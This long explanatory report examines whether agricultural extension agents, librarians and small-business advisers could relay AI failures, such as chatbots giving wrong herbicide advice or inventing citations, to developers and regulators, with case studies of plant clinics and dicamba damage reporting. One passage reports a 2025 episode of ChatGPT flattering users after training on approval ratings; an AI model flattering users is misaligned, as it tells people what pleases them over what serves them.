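# Local Advisory Networks as Channels for Reporting AI Failures to Developers and Regulators

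## What local advisers see when AI systems fail

A local advisory network is an organised group of advisers who share an employer, funder or standard and whom people consult near where they work. Agricultural agents, small-business counsellors and reference librarians belong to such networks. Their clients now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that they did not build and cannot inspect, and some clients tell their advisers when these systems fail. It is an open question whether advisers could collect reports of these failures and pass them on to the companies that build the systems and the authorities that oversee them. No complete channel of this kind seems to exist for AI, although crop protection, medicine and aviation have similar channels.

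Local advisers have many potential clients who use AI. RFD News' *Farm AI Adoption Grows While Trust Questions Remain* reports that 75% of the farmers and ranchers in a 2026 MorganMyers survey had used tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini for their operations, and nearly half of those users did so at least weekly. Estimates for small firms vary widely. *Small Business and Technology* (2025), from the US small-business association NFIB, put the share using AI at 24% in mid-2025. Goldman Sachs' *Ninety-three percent report positive business impact*, based on a 2026 survey run through the bank's own small-business programme, put it at 76%. The samples differ, so growth does not explain the whole gap.

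### Who sees what

A developer is an organisation that builds an AI model or a product based on one. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a farm, clinic, school or shop. The deployer sees the output and deals with the consequences, but rarely employs anyone who could explain what went wrong. NFIB notes that small businesses "don't have an IT department".

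The developer, by contrast, has a record of the conversation but not of what happened afterwards. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers screen inputs and outputs with automatic filters, then run slower checks over the stored logs. This screening catches a great deal, but a log can't show that a crop failed three weeks later. A regulator ordinarily sees neither the log nor the crop. Even in cloud services, where engineers watch their systems closely, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents in one analysis the paper cites. Harm on a farm leaves less of a trace on servers, so developers presumably depend on human reports for a larger share of incidents there.

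Most AI products have a feedback button, but it may be of little use. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 products that ask users for feedback and found the tools hard to discover and their terms unclear. A developer also learns little from a thumbs-down except that somebody was displeased. A thumbs-up can be worse than no feedback. Frik and colleagues recall that in 2025 OpenAI traced a period of flattery in ChatGPT partly to a training signal that drew on such ratings, in which users had approved of answers that were bad for them.

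An adviser might hear about an incident, a near miss or a hazard. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, and a near miss is one in which it could have but did not. Both arise from a hazard, which *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident".

A case from weed control shows the difference between a hazard, a near miss and an incident. For GROW's *Battle of the Bots*, four extension weed scientists put 24 questions typical of farmers to four chatbots. When John Wallace of Penn State asked whether the herbicide metribuzin would control pigweeds that already resist atrazine, DeepSeek's chatbot answered confidently that it would. Wallace's answer is more guarded. Both chemicals block the same part of a plant's photosynthesis, so resistance to one can extend to the other, depending on how the weed resists. A chatbot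 that gives this wrong answer is a hazard. If a farmer buys metribuzin because of the answer but the county agent steps in before the spraying, that is a near miss. It becomes an incident if the farmer sprays, the pigweeds survive and the yield drops.

Definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses, as does the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. The OECD and the EU AI Act, whose legal wording is narrower still, require harm that has already happened. Under those definitions, the agent who stops the spraying in time has no incident to report. A reporting system that accepts only cases of actual harm would lose most of its evidence. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents had done no harm, and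 less than 1% had done major harm.

### One model behind many products

A farmer or shop owner who wants to complain about an AI system often doesn't know whom to contact. In NFIB's survey, 57% of the owners who used AI had introduced it on purpose, while 44% said it had arrived in products they already used. An owner whose accounting software gained an AI feature in an update may not know that a language model produces the suggestions, let alone which company trained the model.

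*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes the chain for hiring software under the EU AI Act. One company supplies a general-purpose model. A second builds an application on it and gives the application, with instructions, to a human resources department, which sees the output and tells applicants its decision. Both companies are developers in the sense used above (the Act calls them providers), and the department is the deployer. If the software ranks a good candidate last, the cause could be the model, the application, or how the department set it up.

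The companies in an AI supply chain may not be able to tell where a failure began either. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) considers a downstream developer that must explain each prediction but cannot probe the upstream model as it could its own. It has to build its explanation from those of its suppliers, which become less reliable as they pass along the chain. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), there is often little disclosure of what lies upstream or downstream in such chains.

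Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user is, since local law can matter. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, through a programming interface or inside other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Most of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text. Many of the AI researchers they consulted did not know which reporting channels existed, even though they specialize in finding flaws, so a feed dealer is unlikely to know where to report one.

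People tend to report problems with ordinary products to whoever is nearest. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers had reported such problems to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% and to a government agency 10%. If complaints about AI follow the same pattern, most will go no further than the firm that sold the product. A local adviser is about as near as the seller but has no interest in defending the product.

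### The networks and their clients

Cooperative Extension is the oldest of the American networks. Extension services are publicly supported and bring research to farmers and farmers' problems back to researchers. *A Smith-Lever Act for the AI Age?* (Frazier, 2025) recounts how the Smith-Lever Act of 1914, the basis of the US system, gave land-grant universities (state institutions with a mission in practical subjects) the task of spreading their findings. Extension staff go to community gatherings, visit farmers and start clubs in schools. They have worked in nearly every US county for more than a century, according to SeedAI's *AI-Ready America*, the record of a January 2026 workshop partly funded by the US National Science Foundation. The network can also act quickly when it has money. SeedAI reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic, 72 land-grant universities reached twenty million people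 with nearly $10 million for vaccine education.

Small Business Development Centers do similar work, advising shopkeepers and other owners on running a firm. SeedAI counts 63 state and territorial systems with more than 1,000 centers. Libraries are more numerous. The Public Library Association sent its survey to 9,217 public library systems (PLA, 2026). Their reference staff help people find and judge sources, lately including some that a chatbot made up. Professional associations serve members of one trade, and much of their influence spreads from peer to peer. SeedAI's participants said that community banks adopt AI once they see another community bank succeed with it.

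Other countries also have extension services, and some may soon use AI to give part of the advice. In *Grounding AI in practice*, written for the agricultural research partnership CGIAR, Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju (2025) see extension as a promising use for generative AI, which could reach more people at lower cost and at any hour. That would complicate the adviser's position, because reporting a failure of the service's own chatbot would mean reporting on an employer.

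These networks are less suited to reporting in one respect, because they are meant to pass information to clients, and a reporting channel must also carry information back from them. The Smith-Lever Act refers to "the giving of instruction and practical demonstrations", which means passing on knowledge from the university. Frazier's proposed "AI Extension" would teach small firms to use AI, judge products critically and spot scams, and SeedAI's participants likewise had adoption in mind.

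Three surveys all suggest that people trust libraries, one type of local adviser. Pew Charitable Trusts' *The New American Library* (2020) reports that 78% of US adults feel libraries help them find trustworthy and reliable information. In Texas Library Association's *Texans Strongly Support Public Libraries According to New Poll*, 89% trusted librarians to select materials that reflect their community's needs. That poll surveyed 1,000 Texan adults in late 2025, according to the association's *Public Library Public Opinion Poll Results*. Hyperallergic's *Trust in US Museums Grows Across Party Lines, Survey Finds* reports that American museum-goers ranked public libraries level with friends as their most trusted source of information, ahead of scientists, news agencies and the government. However, museum-goers don't represent the whole country, one of the polls comes from a library association,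 and trusting librarians to choose books is different from trusting them to handle complaints.

The evidence for the other networks is weaker. SeedAI's participants said that farmers deal with extension agents because the agents have no tie to commercial interests, but this comes from about 100 invited people, several of whom work for extension services or a small-business center. Farmers' trust also depends on the subject. For everyday production decisions, many rely more on other farmers and on agribusiness than on extension. Dealers, however, can overrate their own standing. In Purdue University's *When your customers don't rank you first*, 25.2% of agricultural retailers believed that dealers and retailers were their large customers' most important source of new ideas, but the customers did not rank them first.

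### The path of a report

Before anyone can make use of an AI failure, someone has to notice it, record it, check it, pass it on, combine it with other reports and answer the person who brought it. Librarians have already taken several of these steps with references invented by chatbots.

AI failures are hard to notice because a wrong answer from a chatbot usually reads like a right one. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 20% of US adults said it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. Library patrons often do not notice the error at all, and ask for a book that the librarian then discovers does not exist. Vergano reports in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that the Library of Virginia estimates ChatGPT now generates 15% of the library's emailed reference questions, some of them with invented citations.

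To record a failure, an adviser saves the question, the answer, the date, and the product's name and version before the client closes the window. When a researcher sends a librarian only a citation, most of these details are missing and the librarian has to ask for them. The Library of Virginia plans to take a first step by asking researchers to disclose when a source came from AI.

Advisers add most by checking what AI systems produce. Emilia Marcyk, head of reference at Michigan State University Libraries, checks a citation by looking where the article would have appeared if it were real, though she admits that this proves nothing definitively. Unique archival documents are harder to verify, and the Library of Virginia expects to limit the time its staff spend on verification. Checking farm advice takes local knowledge. For Penn State Extension's *Should I Trust AI for Farm Decisions?*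 (2026), an extension educator rated eight AI systems' answers to ten questions about growing cucumbers and judged some answers potentially harmful under local conditions. The developers have since replaced some of those models, so the ratings are partly out of date, but newer models do not remove the need for someone who knows the county. An adviser can also read the label on the herbicide container. Michael Flessner, one of GROW's testers, noted that many versions of a label circulate online and that only "the one on the jug" counts.

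Advisers also need somewhere to send their reports. Marcyk's account reached the AI Incident Database because a journalist happened to call. The database entry, *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026), is a copy of a radio station's story. It includes no model version or specific failed answer, so a developer could do little with it.

Combining reports shows whether several failures share a cause. In 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI Hallucinated Books*, the reference librarian Eddie Kristan describes a summer in which patrons kept asking for the same non-existent titles by real authors. The titles came from a reading list that a freelancer had produced with AI and that ran in special editions of the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer. A librarian who received only one such request would have suspected the patron's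 chatbot, but several requests together pointed to the newspapers. They also showed that a dozen complaints could come from a single bad output.

It is easy to forget to reply to the person who reported a failure. Microsoft's design guidelines, which Frik and colleagues quote, advise developers to consider how to tell users that their feedback has arrived, but give no method. An adviser has a stronger reason than a developer to follow up, because the client will be back next month with another question and will remember whether anything came of the last one.

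### Three uses, three standards of proof

How good a report must be depends on its purpose. Sidhu and colleagues list the purpose of incident reports among the field's open problems, since each purpose calls for different information. Three purposes matter for an adviser: helping a developer find a fault, alerting a regulator to a pattern, and supporting a claim in a dispute. A report of the metribuzin answer could serve any of them, but each would need very different evidence.

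To find the fault, a developer needs the exact question and answer, along with the model, version and access channel. One careful report can be enough, even if nobody has lost a crop, provided the developer does not dismiss it when a single retry fails to reproduce the fault. GROW's testers often got a different answer when they asked the same question a second or third time.

A regulator can work with weaker reports if there are enough of them. Ten farmers in four counties who received similar advice are a reason to investigate, even if half of them kept no screenshot. But such reports are hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues point out that it is unsettled whether a failure that recurs across many users is one incident or many. Ten reports also mean little until someone knows roughly how many farmers asked for advice.

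A claim in a dispute concerns one farmer, who must show that the chatbot gave this answer, that the answer led to the decision to spray, and that the loss came from resistant pigweed rather than from rain or a badly set sprayer. Purchase receipts, spray records and a resistance test on the surviving weeds would all matter to the claim, but would be of little interest to the developer's engineers. The law sometimes helps with the evidence. In the hiring case, the EU AI Act gives applicants a right to an explanation, and the human resources department must be able to set out the main elements of its decision.

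These uses can also conflict. Wei and Heim distinguish reporting for learning from reporting for accountability and find that systems rarely manage both, because the two goals require conflicting designs. People report more freely when nobody can identify or punish them, but an anonymous report is hard to follow up and is weak support for a claim. An extension agent who promises a grower confidentiality to hear about a near miss cannot easily act as that grower's witness later, so the agent has to decide which kind of report it is before writing anything down.

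## Plant clinics: from a farmer's question to a national pest record

Extension services have tried before to make information flow in both directions. One large attempt was Training and Visit, a system for managing extension staff. The World Bank promoted it in more than 50 developing countries between 1975 and 1998, according to *The rise and fall of training and visit extension* by Anderson, Feder and Ganguly (2006). The reasoning, as the development institute ODI describes it, was that most countries had plenty of field workers who achieved little but might achieve more with regular training, fewer tasks and steadier contact with farmers.

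Kenya adopted the system in 1982. Village-level workers were to visit farmers often, pass on technical messages and tell researchers about the problems they found. The World Bank's *Agricultural Extension* (1999), an evaluation of the Kenyan projects, found that ties between research and extension improved, but that the system gave farmers "little or no voice". Most of the planned visits did not happen. Agents were supposed to see 10 to 15% of farmers every two weeks, or 20 to 30% every month. In the evaluators' survey, 2% of all farmers met an agent at least monthly in their own or a neighbour's field. Even among the "contact farmers", whom the service had picked for regular meetings, only 7% did. Most farmers got their information from public meetings, which suit a simple announcement better than a discussion of one diseased plant. When a funding stoppage disrupted field work for almost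 all of 1996, 60% of the contact farmers noticed no change.

Agents also tended to work with better-off farmers, so the problems that did reach researchers probably came from those farmers. Anderson and colleagues attribute the end of Training and Visit mainly to running costs that national budgets could not cover.

### From a sick plant to a database

At plant clinics, farmers visit the adviser rather than the other way around. CABI, an international organisation for agriculture and the environment, has led the largest such effort, Plantwise, since 2011. *The Plant Clinic Network in the Plantwise Programme in Africa* (Otieno, 2022) reports that by 2020 the programme had trained more than 13,000 "plant doctors" and set up more than 5,000 clinics, and farmers had brought them over 1.5 million queries.

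*Tools for pest and disease management by stakeholders* (Otieno, Ochilo and colleagues, 2021) describes how a clinic works. It opens weekly or fortnightly at a market, village centre or other gathering place, and the farmer brings a sample of the affected crop. The plant doctor is usually an extension worker who has taken two short courses, one on recognising pests by their symptoms and running a clinic, the other on giving advice. After asking about the crop's history, the doctor rules out causes one by one, names the problem and writes a recommendation on a prescription form. The form also records the farmer's name, the crop, the area planted and the area affected. The farmer takes the form home or gets the advice by text message, and the doctor keeps a copy. The form is worth filling in even if nobody higher up reads it, because the farmer gets written advice.

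Plant doctors who cannot identify a problem can ask for help. By the end of 2019, plant doctors in at least 27 countries had set up chat groups where they posted photographs, and some of these groups included specialists. Plant doctors can also send samples to national experts or to CABI's laboratory in England. In Sri Lanka, a plant doctor posted pictures of an unknown insect to a Telegram group. It was the banana skipper, a threat to the country's banana industry, and the post led to a national response.

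The doctor's copy of the form goes into the Plantwise Online Management System, which holds a database for each country. Staff first correct spelling and typing errors and standardise the terms. In some countries, national experts then check each diagnosis and recommendation.

### Five questions for a diagnosis

Plantwise's *Data validation and analysis* (2014), a set of training slides, gives the checks in full. The validator puts five questions to every diagnosis.

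| Question | Possible answers | What the validator does |
|---|---|---|
| Has the doctor made a diagnosis? | Yes, no | Rejects a blank, a bare symptom such as "rot" or "wilt", or a form that names more than one cause |
| Is it specific? | Group (fungus), non-specific (mites), specific (early blight) | Records the level; all three can pass |
| Is it plausible for this crop and country? | Yes, no | If no, follows up |
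| Do the recorded symptoms support it? | Yes, partly, no | If no, rejects; if partly, accepts and notes the poor description |
| Is it definitive? | Yes, no | If many other causes produce the same symptoms, flags the record but keeps it |

When a record is implausible because nobody has found that pest on that crop in that country, the Plantwise validator follows it up. The record may be a mistake, but one stated purpose of the checks is to find new or emerging pests, and the first report of a new pest will always be implausible. The slides are slightly inconsistent about whether the record is also rejected. One slide rejects it "but with follow up recommended", while the table of outcomes lists only the follow-up.

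The fall armyworm, a caterpillar, began to invade Africa in 2016. The first clinic form in Ghana to name it would have failed the third question. In 2015, none of the 344 maize queries in Ghana's clinic data concerned the armyworm. It accounted for 14% of 1,496 maize queries in 2016 and 85% of 4,845 in 2017. If validators had simply deleted implausible records, they would have lost the earliest armyworm reports, which were the most useful.

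Validators also check the advice. They reject a recommendation if it would not work against the diagnosed problem, if the farmer could not practically carry it out, or if it involves a chemical that is not registered in the country or is banned or restricted by international agreements. They also note whether it covers the main options and gives enough detail, but only as feedback to the doctor. These checks can expose advisers' errors. Otieno and colleagues report that clinic data showed advisers in some countries still recommending pesticides that international conventions restrict because of their toxicity. Plantwise raised the matter through national institutions, and such recommendations became less common.

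Validators could ask the same five questions about a report of an AI failure, but the questions would have the same weakness. The validator sees only the form, not the plant, and so can check whether a record makes sense but not whether it is correct. If a new disease looks like a familiar one, the doctor may write down the familiar name with matching symptoms, and the validator will accept the record or, at most, flag it as not definitive.

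### Speed and accuracy

This process was slow when clinics used paper forms. Parr, then CABI's head of open data, described a pilot in Kenya that gave plant doctors tablet computers. Over 12 months, 60 doctors from 30 clinics submitted 4,000 electronic forms, and the time for a record to arrive fell from around 100 days to 20. The tablets' fixed lists of terms made the data cleaner, and CABI estimated that tablets could cost over 20% less than paper forms. These were early findings from the organisation running the pilot, and the volume was modest, at slightly more than one form per doctor per week. Otieno and colleagues later described data transfer as close to real time wherever clinics have tablets.

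A faster form does not help if it leaves out what the receiving body needs. TreeAlert, a British service for reporting sick trees, began as a smartphone app for ash dieback, a fungal disease. *The role of passive surveillance and citizen science in plant health* (Brown, Pérez-Sierra and colleagues, 2020) describes how the app brought in a very large number of reports, many with a vague location or no usable photograph. Staff had to email or phone almost every reporter, which left little time for laboratory work, and fewer than 1% of the reports led to a confirmed case. The developers rebuilt TreeAlert as a website that requires certain fields, a location on a map and three photographs: the whole tree, the symptom in context and a close-up. Reports fell at first, but 29% of them now led to confirmed cases. Some of that rise may have come from the spread of the disease, since a sick ash was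 more likely to have dieback in later years, but a thirtyfold improvement is hard to explain without the new form.

How often trained observers misread a plant is harder to establish, because someone has to know the right answer. Combes, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking plant health survey data*, measured it for volunteers rather than plant doctors. They trained 23 people to recognise three symptoms of acute oak decline, a disease of Britain's native oaks, and sent them round up to 175 labelled trees that an expert had monitored for over a decade. The symptoms were dark fluid weeping from the trunk, cracks in the bark, and D-shaped holes 3 to 5 millimetres wide that a beetle leaves behind. For each volunteer the researchers calculated two figures:

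- sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of trees with the symptom that the volunteer caught
- specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives), the share of trees without it that the volunteer correctly passed

Both varied widely between people and between symptoms, despite the shared training. Volunteers identified weeping most reliably. They rarely reported a beetle hole that wasn't there but often missed one that was, and on bark cracks many did about as well as chance. They also caught a symptom more often when the tree had a lot of it, which is a problem for early warning because the first cases of an outbreak tend to be faint.

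Few networks have an expert who has known every case for ten years. Combes and colleagues therefore tested, on simulated surveys, a way of estimating the same figures without one. Each surveyor looks for two symptoms at two sites, one more diseased than the other. Every tree then shows one of four patterns: both symptoms seen, only the first, only the second, or neither. If π is the share of diseased trees at a site, and Se and Sp are the surveyor's sensitivity and specificity for each symptom, the chance of seeing both is

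π·Se₁·Se₂ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

The other three patterns have similar formulas. Because the four shares add up to one, each site gives three independent numbers, so two sites give six. This matches the number of unknowns: the two values of π, plus a sensitivity and a specificity for each symptom. With 80 trees per site, the estimates came reasonably close to the true values, provided the researchers started with a fair idea of how common the disease was at each site. This simple version assumes that mistakes on one symptom are unrelated to mistakes on the other, and a longer version drops that assumption. In principle, an advisory network could estimate its own advisers' accuracy this way.

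### Who used the records

Much of the documented use came from the programme itself. Farmers' queries showed Plantwise where guidance was missing, and it wrote 3,470 of the more than 10,500 reference documents in its online library. Supervisors used the checks on diagnoses to decide what training plant doctors needed. Researchers outside the programme have also used clinic records. *Plant disease prescription recommendation based on electronic medical records* used more than 44,000 records from 115 clinics in Beijing as data for a system that recommends treatments. Those records were more detailed than the standard form, with the date of onset, growth stage, affected plant parts and severity.

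The more ambitious use of clinic data was to help governments decide where to spend money on pest control. Otieno and colleagues, all CABI staff, concede that this was "still not widespread". They suspect that plant health authorities in many developing countries make little use of data in general, in which case a better database would not have changed much.

Governments also control who sees the records, through national institutions that own the data. They do this partly to protect farmers' personal details and partly because news of a pest can affect exports. Other pest databases have similar controls. *Maize lethal necrosis (MLN)* describes one for a destructive maize disease in Africa. In that database, records become public only after authorised managers in each country approve them.

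This can cancel out the speed of the clinics. Parr describes a new disease that spread across East Africa and turned up at clinics long before its official report under the International Plant Protection Convention, the treaty that governs such notices. CABI could not warn neighbouring countries on its own, because it did not own the data. The disease could therefore reach new areas before local researchers, input suppliers or nearby farmers had heard of it. Parr proposes giving governments and farmers incentives to share data rather than more obligations. Seven years later Otieno still listed data policies that restrict sharing "unnecessarily" as an obstacle. An AI developer that collects reports about its own model has a similar reason to withhold them, and a grower's adviser would have no more right than CABI to publish the developer's data. Plant diseases, unlike damage from the herbicide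 dicamba, have no manufacturer that could dispute the diagnosis.

The programme continues as PlantwisePlus, funded by the Netherlands, the European Commission, Britain and Switzerland. In December 2021 the PlantwisePlus Blog announced a national data centre in Karachi for records from more than 1,000 clinics in Pakistan, where provincial departments had been running separate servers at high cost. In September 2026 the blog reported findings from the programme's work in Kenya and Pakistan on why farmers keep using risky pesticides.

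Banda, Kadzamira and Phiri (2025), in *Plant Clinics for Improved Plant Health Systems*, interviewed five plant doctors in Malawi and checked their accounts with five national experts. They found that in practice most clinics there do not keep to the weekly or fortnightly schedule. Few extension workers have had the training, many lack a working smartphone or money for mobile data, and some records are out of date or exist only on paper, which makes them hard to move into the national system. The sample is small, but the complaints are about ordinary running costs, the same kind that ended Training and Visit.

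### Who comes to a clinic

Even complete and accurate clinic records describe only the farmers who came, and others may have different problems. In an example from the Plantwise slides, half of a country's farmers are women but 70% of a clinic's visitors are men, so the data lean towards the pests of men's crops. Similarly, a clinic that sees mostly cocoa growers will report mostly cocoa pests, even if the worst problem in the district is on cassava.

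Karubanga, Matsiko and Danielsen (2017), in *Access and Coverage*, found such a bias in Uganda. The country had hoped that clinics would reach beyond the selected groups and crops that ordinary extension served. But at five clinics in two districts, attendance was fairly low and the visitors were mostly middle-aged men, even though the clinics were held in public markets open to anyone.

A count of pest reports also needs a denominator, the number of sites people checked. In an example from the 2020 review by Brown and colleagues, 100 sightings of a pest mean that 10% of sites have it if people checked 1,000 sites, but 0.1% if they checked 100,000. People seldom report finding nothing, so the number of sites checked is usually missing.

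Voluntary reports can nevertheless map a disease well, and the best evidence comes from acute oak decline. *Integrating regulatory surveys and citizen science to map outbreaks of forest diseases* (Brown, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2017) uses 174 reports of the disease from landowners and the public in England and Wales. Nobody knew whether these reports showed where the disease was or only where people were paying attention, so in 2013 surveyors visited 116 woodlands, with equal effort across both countries. They found 17 new diseased sites, all close to sites already reported, and no sign of a large outbreak in a region without reports.

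A second survey, in 2014, chose woodlands at random, but only within about 75 kilometres of known cases. It added 22 sites, and their distribution again resembled that of the reports. This survey is a weaker test than the first because the researchers had used the reports to set its boundary. Meanwhile, the public sent in another 33 reports, three of them from map squares where the surveyors had found nothing.

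The match concerns where the disease was, not how much of it there was. Of the 116 woodlands visited, 17 (about 15%) had the disease without anyone having reported it. Conditions for reporting were also favourable, because a trunk that weeps dark fluid is easy to notice, staff confirmed the cases with laboratory tests, and the authorities had worked to inform woodland owners. A chatbot's wrong answer that reads like a right one is harder to notice, like the 3-millimetre beetle hole.

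A survey of tree health open to everybody did worse. *How Effective Are Citizen Scientists at Contributing to Government Tree Health* (Slawson and Moffat, 2020) reviews a British project in which an estimated 39,000 people, many of them schoolchildren, completed 2,807 surveys. About 83% of the participants had never worked with trees, and nearly 60% of the trees stood in streets, schools, parks or gardens. The results were only partly useful to specialists. Slawson and Moffat conclude that people with some expertise are likely to produce more reliable data, which favours advisers over a general appeal to the public.

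Another British project, Observatree, partly solves the denominator problem. It trains about 200 volunteers to look for 22 pests and diseases, and asks them to record healthy trees as well as sick ones. In five years they sent in over 10,000 reports, most of them on healthy trees, which gives scientists a baseline if a new disease arrives. To build a similar baseline, an advisory network's staff would have to ask clients about AI advice that had worked, since few people visit an extension office to report a success.

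## Dicamba: extension scientists count the damage from a commercial product

Dicamba is a weedkiller that American farmers have used for more than fifty years. Starting in 2017, extension scientists collected reports of injured crops, estimated how much damage went unreported, and argued with the manufacturer about the cause. A federal court later relied on their figures when it struck down the product's approval. An adviser who reports a faulty AI product could end up in a similar position.

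Dicamba kills broadleaf plants, including soybeans, grapes and many trees, and it easily moves off the field where a farmer sprays it, so farmers used it mostly before planting. Monsanto, which the German company Bayer bought in 2018, changed this by selling soybean and cotton seed with a gene that lets the crop survive dicamba. Farmers who plant this seed can spray "over the top" of the growing crop and kill only the weeds, including those that resist the common herbicide glyphosate. But that means spraying in summer, when heat makes dicamba evaporate. Monsanto, BASF and DuPont developed versions that evaporate less, and in late 2016 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began granting them two-year approvals.

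In *National Family Farm Coalition v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Fletcher (2020) recounts that EPA expected the label restrictions to "eliminate any offsite exposures". The approvals would lapse unless EPA found that off-site damage was not occurring at "unacceptable frequencies or levels". Whether the products stayed on the market could therefore depend on the number of incidents.

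Outside scientists could do little to test EPA's expectation before the products went on sale, so the 2017 growing season was in effect the first large independent test. Monsanto tested its version on two small fields, 3.4 acres in Georgia and 9.6 acres in Texas, and did not release it for independent study. Bob Scott, who studies weeds at the University of Arkansas, recalls in Michigan Public's *Monsanto Attacks Scientists After Studies Show Trouble For Weedkiller Dicamba* that he and his colleagues had asked for several years to do more testing.

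### Two counts of the damage

Farmers planted the new seed on 27 million acres in 2017. Reports of injured crops came first from the Bootheel, a corner of Missouri, and then from across the South, the Midwest and the Dakotas. By early June Scott was getting three or four calls a day, and sometimes as many as twelve. The companies kept telling Kevin Bradley, a professor of weed science at the University of Missouri, that the problem was not big nationally, so he began to collect figures from other states.

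Bradley published two series of figures, each with a map. The first was the number of investigations that state departments of agriculture had opened into suspected dicamba injury, which had reached 2,708 by 15 October 2017. The second was an estimate of the soybean acreage dicamba had injured, which by the same date was about 3.6 million acres in 24 states, or around 4% of the national crop.

Bradley (2018), in *July 15 Dicamba injury update*, explains that the official series depends on people complaining to the state, which then investigates. Many of these cases were still open because the agencies had two or three times their normal caseload and usually no extra staff. The acreage series came from university weed scientists. Each estimated the damage in their own state from what extension agents and other trusted sources told them, so a field could count even if nobody had filed a complaint.

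The two series cannot be converted into each other, because investigations concern any injured plant, while the estimates cover only soybeans. An investigation can also be of almost any size. *Status of Over-the-Top Dicamba*, an EPA memorandum (Tindall, Becker and colleagues, 2021), mentions a single incident in Arkansas that covered 160,000 acres. According to Bradley, the main reason for publishing the estimates was that "much more happens" than is reported to the state departments.

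An official case has a complainant and a location that an inspector can visit, but the count of cases leaves out people who don't report damage. The agents' estimates include those people but rely on expert judgement. An outsider cannot easily check how an agent arrived at a number, or whether two agents counted the same field. The estimates were still credible because dicamba injury is easy to recognise from the cupped leaves. Bad advice from a chatbot leaves no such mark on a crop, so agents could not estimate its extent by looking at fields.

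EPA's *Dicamba/Auxin Formulations* (2017), a set of slides for a committee meeting that November, reproduces Bradley's maps and gives the totals of 2,708 investigations and more than 3.6 million acres.

### User error or product fault

The companies and the scientists disagreed most about what caused the damage. Dicamba can leave a field as droplets if the wind is too strong or the sprayer moves too fast. It can also leave as vapour, hours or days after spraying. A careful farmer can prevent much of the droplet drift but has far less control over the vapour, which depends on the product and the weather.

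Monsanto blamed the people who sprayed dicamba. Scott Partridge, a vice president of the company, said in a Michigan Public story that Monsanto had checked more than a thousand cases and that "in 88 percent of those instances, the label was not followed". He said farmers and contractors had sprayed too close to neighbouring fields, used the wrong nozzles or failed to clean their equipment properly. He thought education could fix all of these mistakes.

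Even if Monsanto judged every case correctly, finding label violations in 88% of harmful applications does not show that the violations caused the damage. The figure means little without the violation rate among harmless applications. If that rate was also 88%, the violations would not explain why only some applications caused damage. Violations may well have been common, because the label was very hard to follow. An Iowa farm co-operative calculated that the 2017 label left its sprayers only 44 hours of legal working time. In 2018 a Kentucky grain producer described a field surrounded by sensitive crops. It could not be sprayed legally, because the label prohibited spraying in still air and when the wind blew towards a sensitive crop. An AI developer who finds that a deployer ignored the instructions would need the same comparison with harmless use before blaming the deployer.

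The university scientists looked for evidence that would distinguish between the two explanations. Droplets from a sprayer usually leave a plume of injury that fades with distance. Bradley, Scott and their colleagues instead found hundred-acre fields with cupped leaves from end to end, and injured orchards far from any sprayed field. Both patterns fit vapour better than droplets.

Scott's team also tested whether dicamba could injure soybeans without any error by the farmer. They sprayed trays of soil with dicamba products at a distant site, carried the trays into an unsprayed soybean field and left them between the rows for 48 hours, under plastic tunnels open at both ends. The soybeans next to the trays developed curled leaves and stopped growing properly. However, the tunnels probably held in some of the vapour. The experiment therefore shows that dicamba can evaporate and injure a crop,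 but not how many of the 3.6 million acres were injured this way.

Differences between state rules in 2018 gave some further evidence that heat and evaporation were to blame. Minnesota banned over-the-top spraying after 20 June and on days when the field temperature exceeded 85°F (29°C), and its complaints fell from 250 to 29. Illinois added no restrictions to the federal label, and its complaints rose from 245 to 330. But Minnesota's rules also reduced total spraying, which would have cut complaints whatever the cause.

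Monsanto evaluated 450 of the calls it received in 2018 and found only eight incidents that evaporation of its product might have caused. It suggested instead that corn growers had sprayed older dicamba products, since many of the injured fields were 50 to 100 feet from corn. By this account, such injuries had occurred for years, and farmers noticed them because of publicity about the new products.

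Fletcher answers with the history of complaints. Farmers had sprayed dicamba on corn for decades without many complaints from neighbours, and their use of it had fallen from 21–29% of corn acreage in the mid-1990s to about 12% in 2012. In 16 states, complaints about drift from any herbicide averaged slightly under 1,000 a year from 2013 to 2015. They rose to just under 1,250 in 2016, when farmers could buy the new seed but not yet the new herbicides and some reportedly sprayed older dicamba illegally. In 2017 they passed 3,000. The timing alone doesn't rule out the publicity theory, because publicity grew along with sales. But Monsanto had no evidence for the theory, and its paper doesn't indicate that anyone asked the corn growers what they sprayed.

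EPA at first acted mainly on the user-error explanation. Its new label for 2018 required trained and certified applicators, lowered the maximum wind speed from 15 to 10 miles per hour and limited spraying to daylight. These changes would do little to reduce evaporation. By 2026, EPA's *Registration of Dicamba for Use on Dicamba-Tolerant Crops* described vapour drift as "one of the main causes of off-target damage".

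### How much went unreported

Several people and agencies tried to estimate how many cases of dicamba injury the authorities never heard about.

| Who made the estimate | Share of cases reported | Reported to | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, 2017 | About 1 in 5 | State agriculture departments | Not explained |
| Most Iowa State University extension agronomists, 2018 | Less than 1 in 4 | Iowa's agriculture department | Survey of the agronomists |
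| An official at the Office of Indiana State Chemist, 2017 | 1 in 10 | That office | The official's own estimate |
| EPA, 2020 | About 1 in 25 | EPA | Comparison with a survey of soybean growers |

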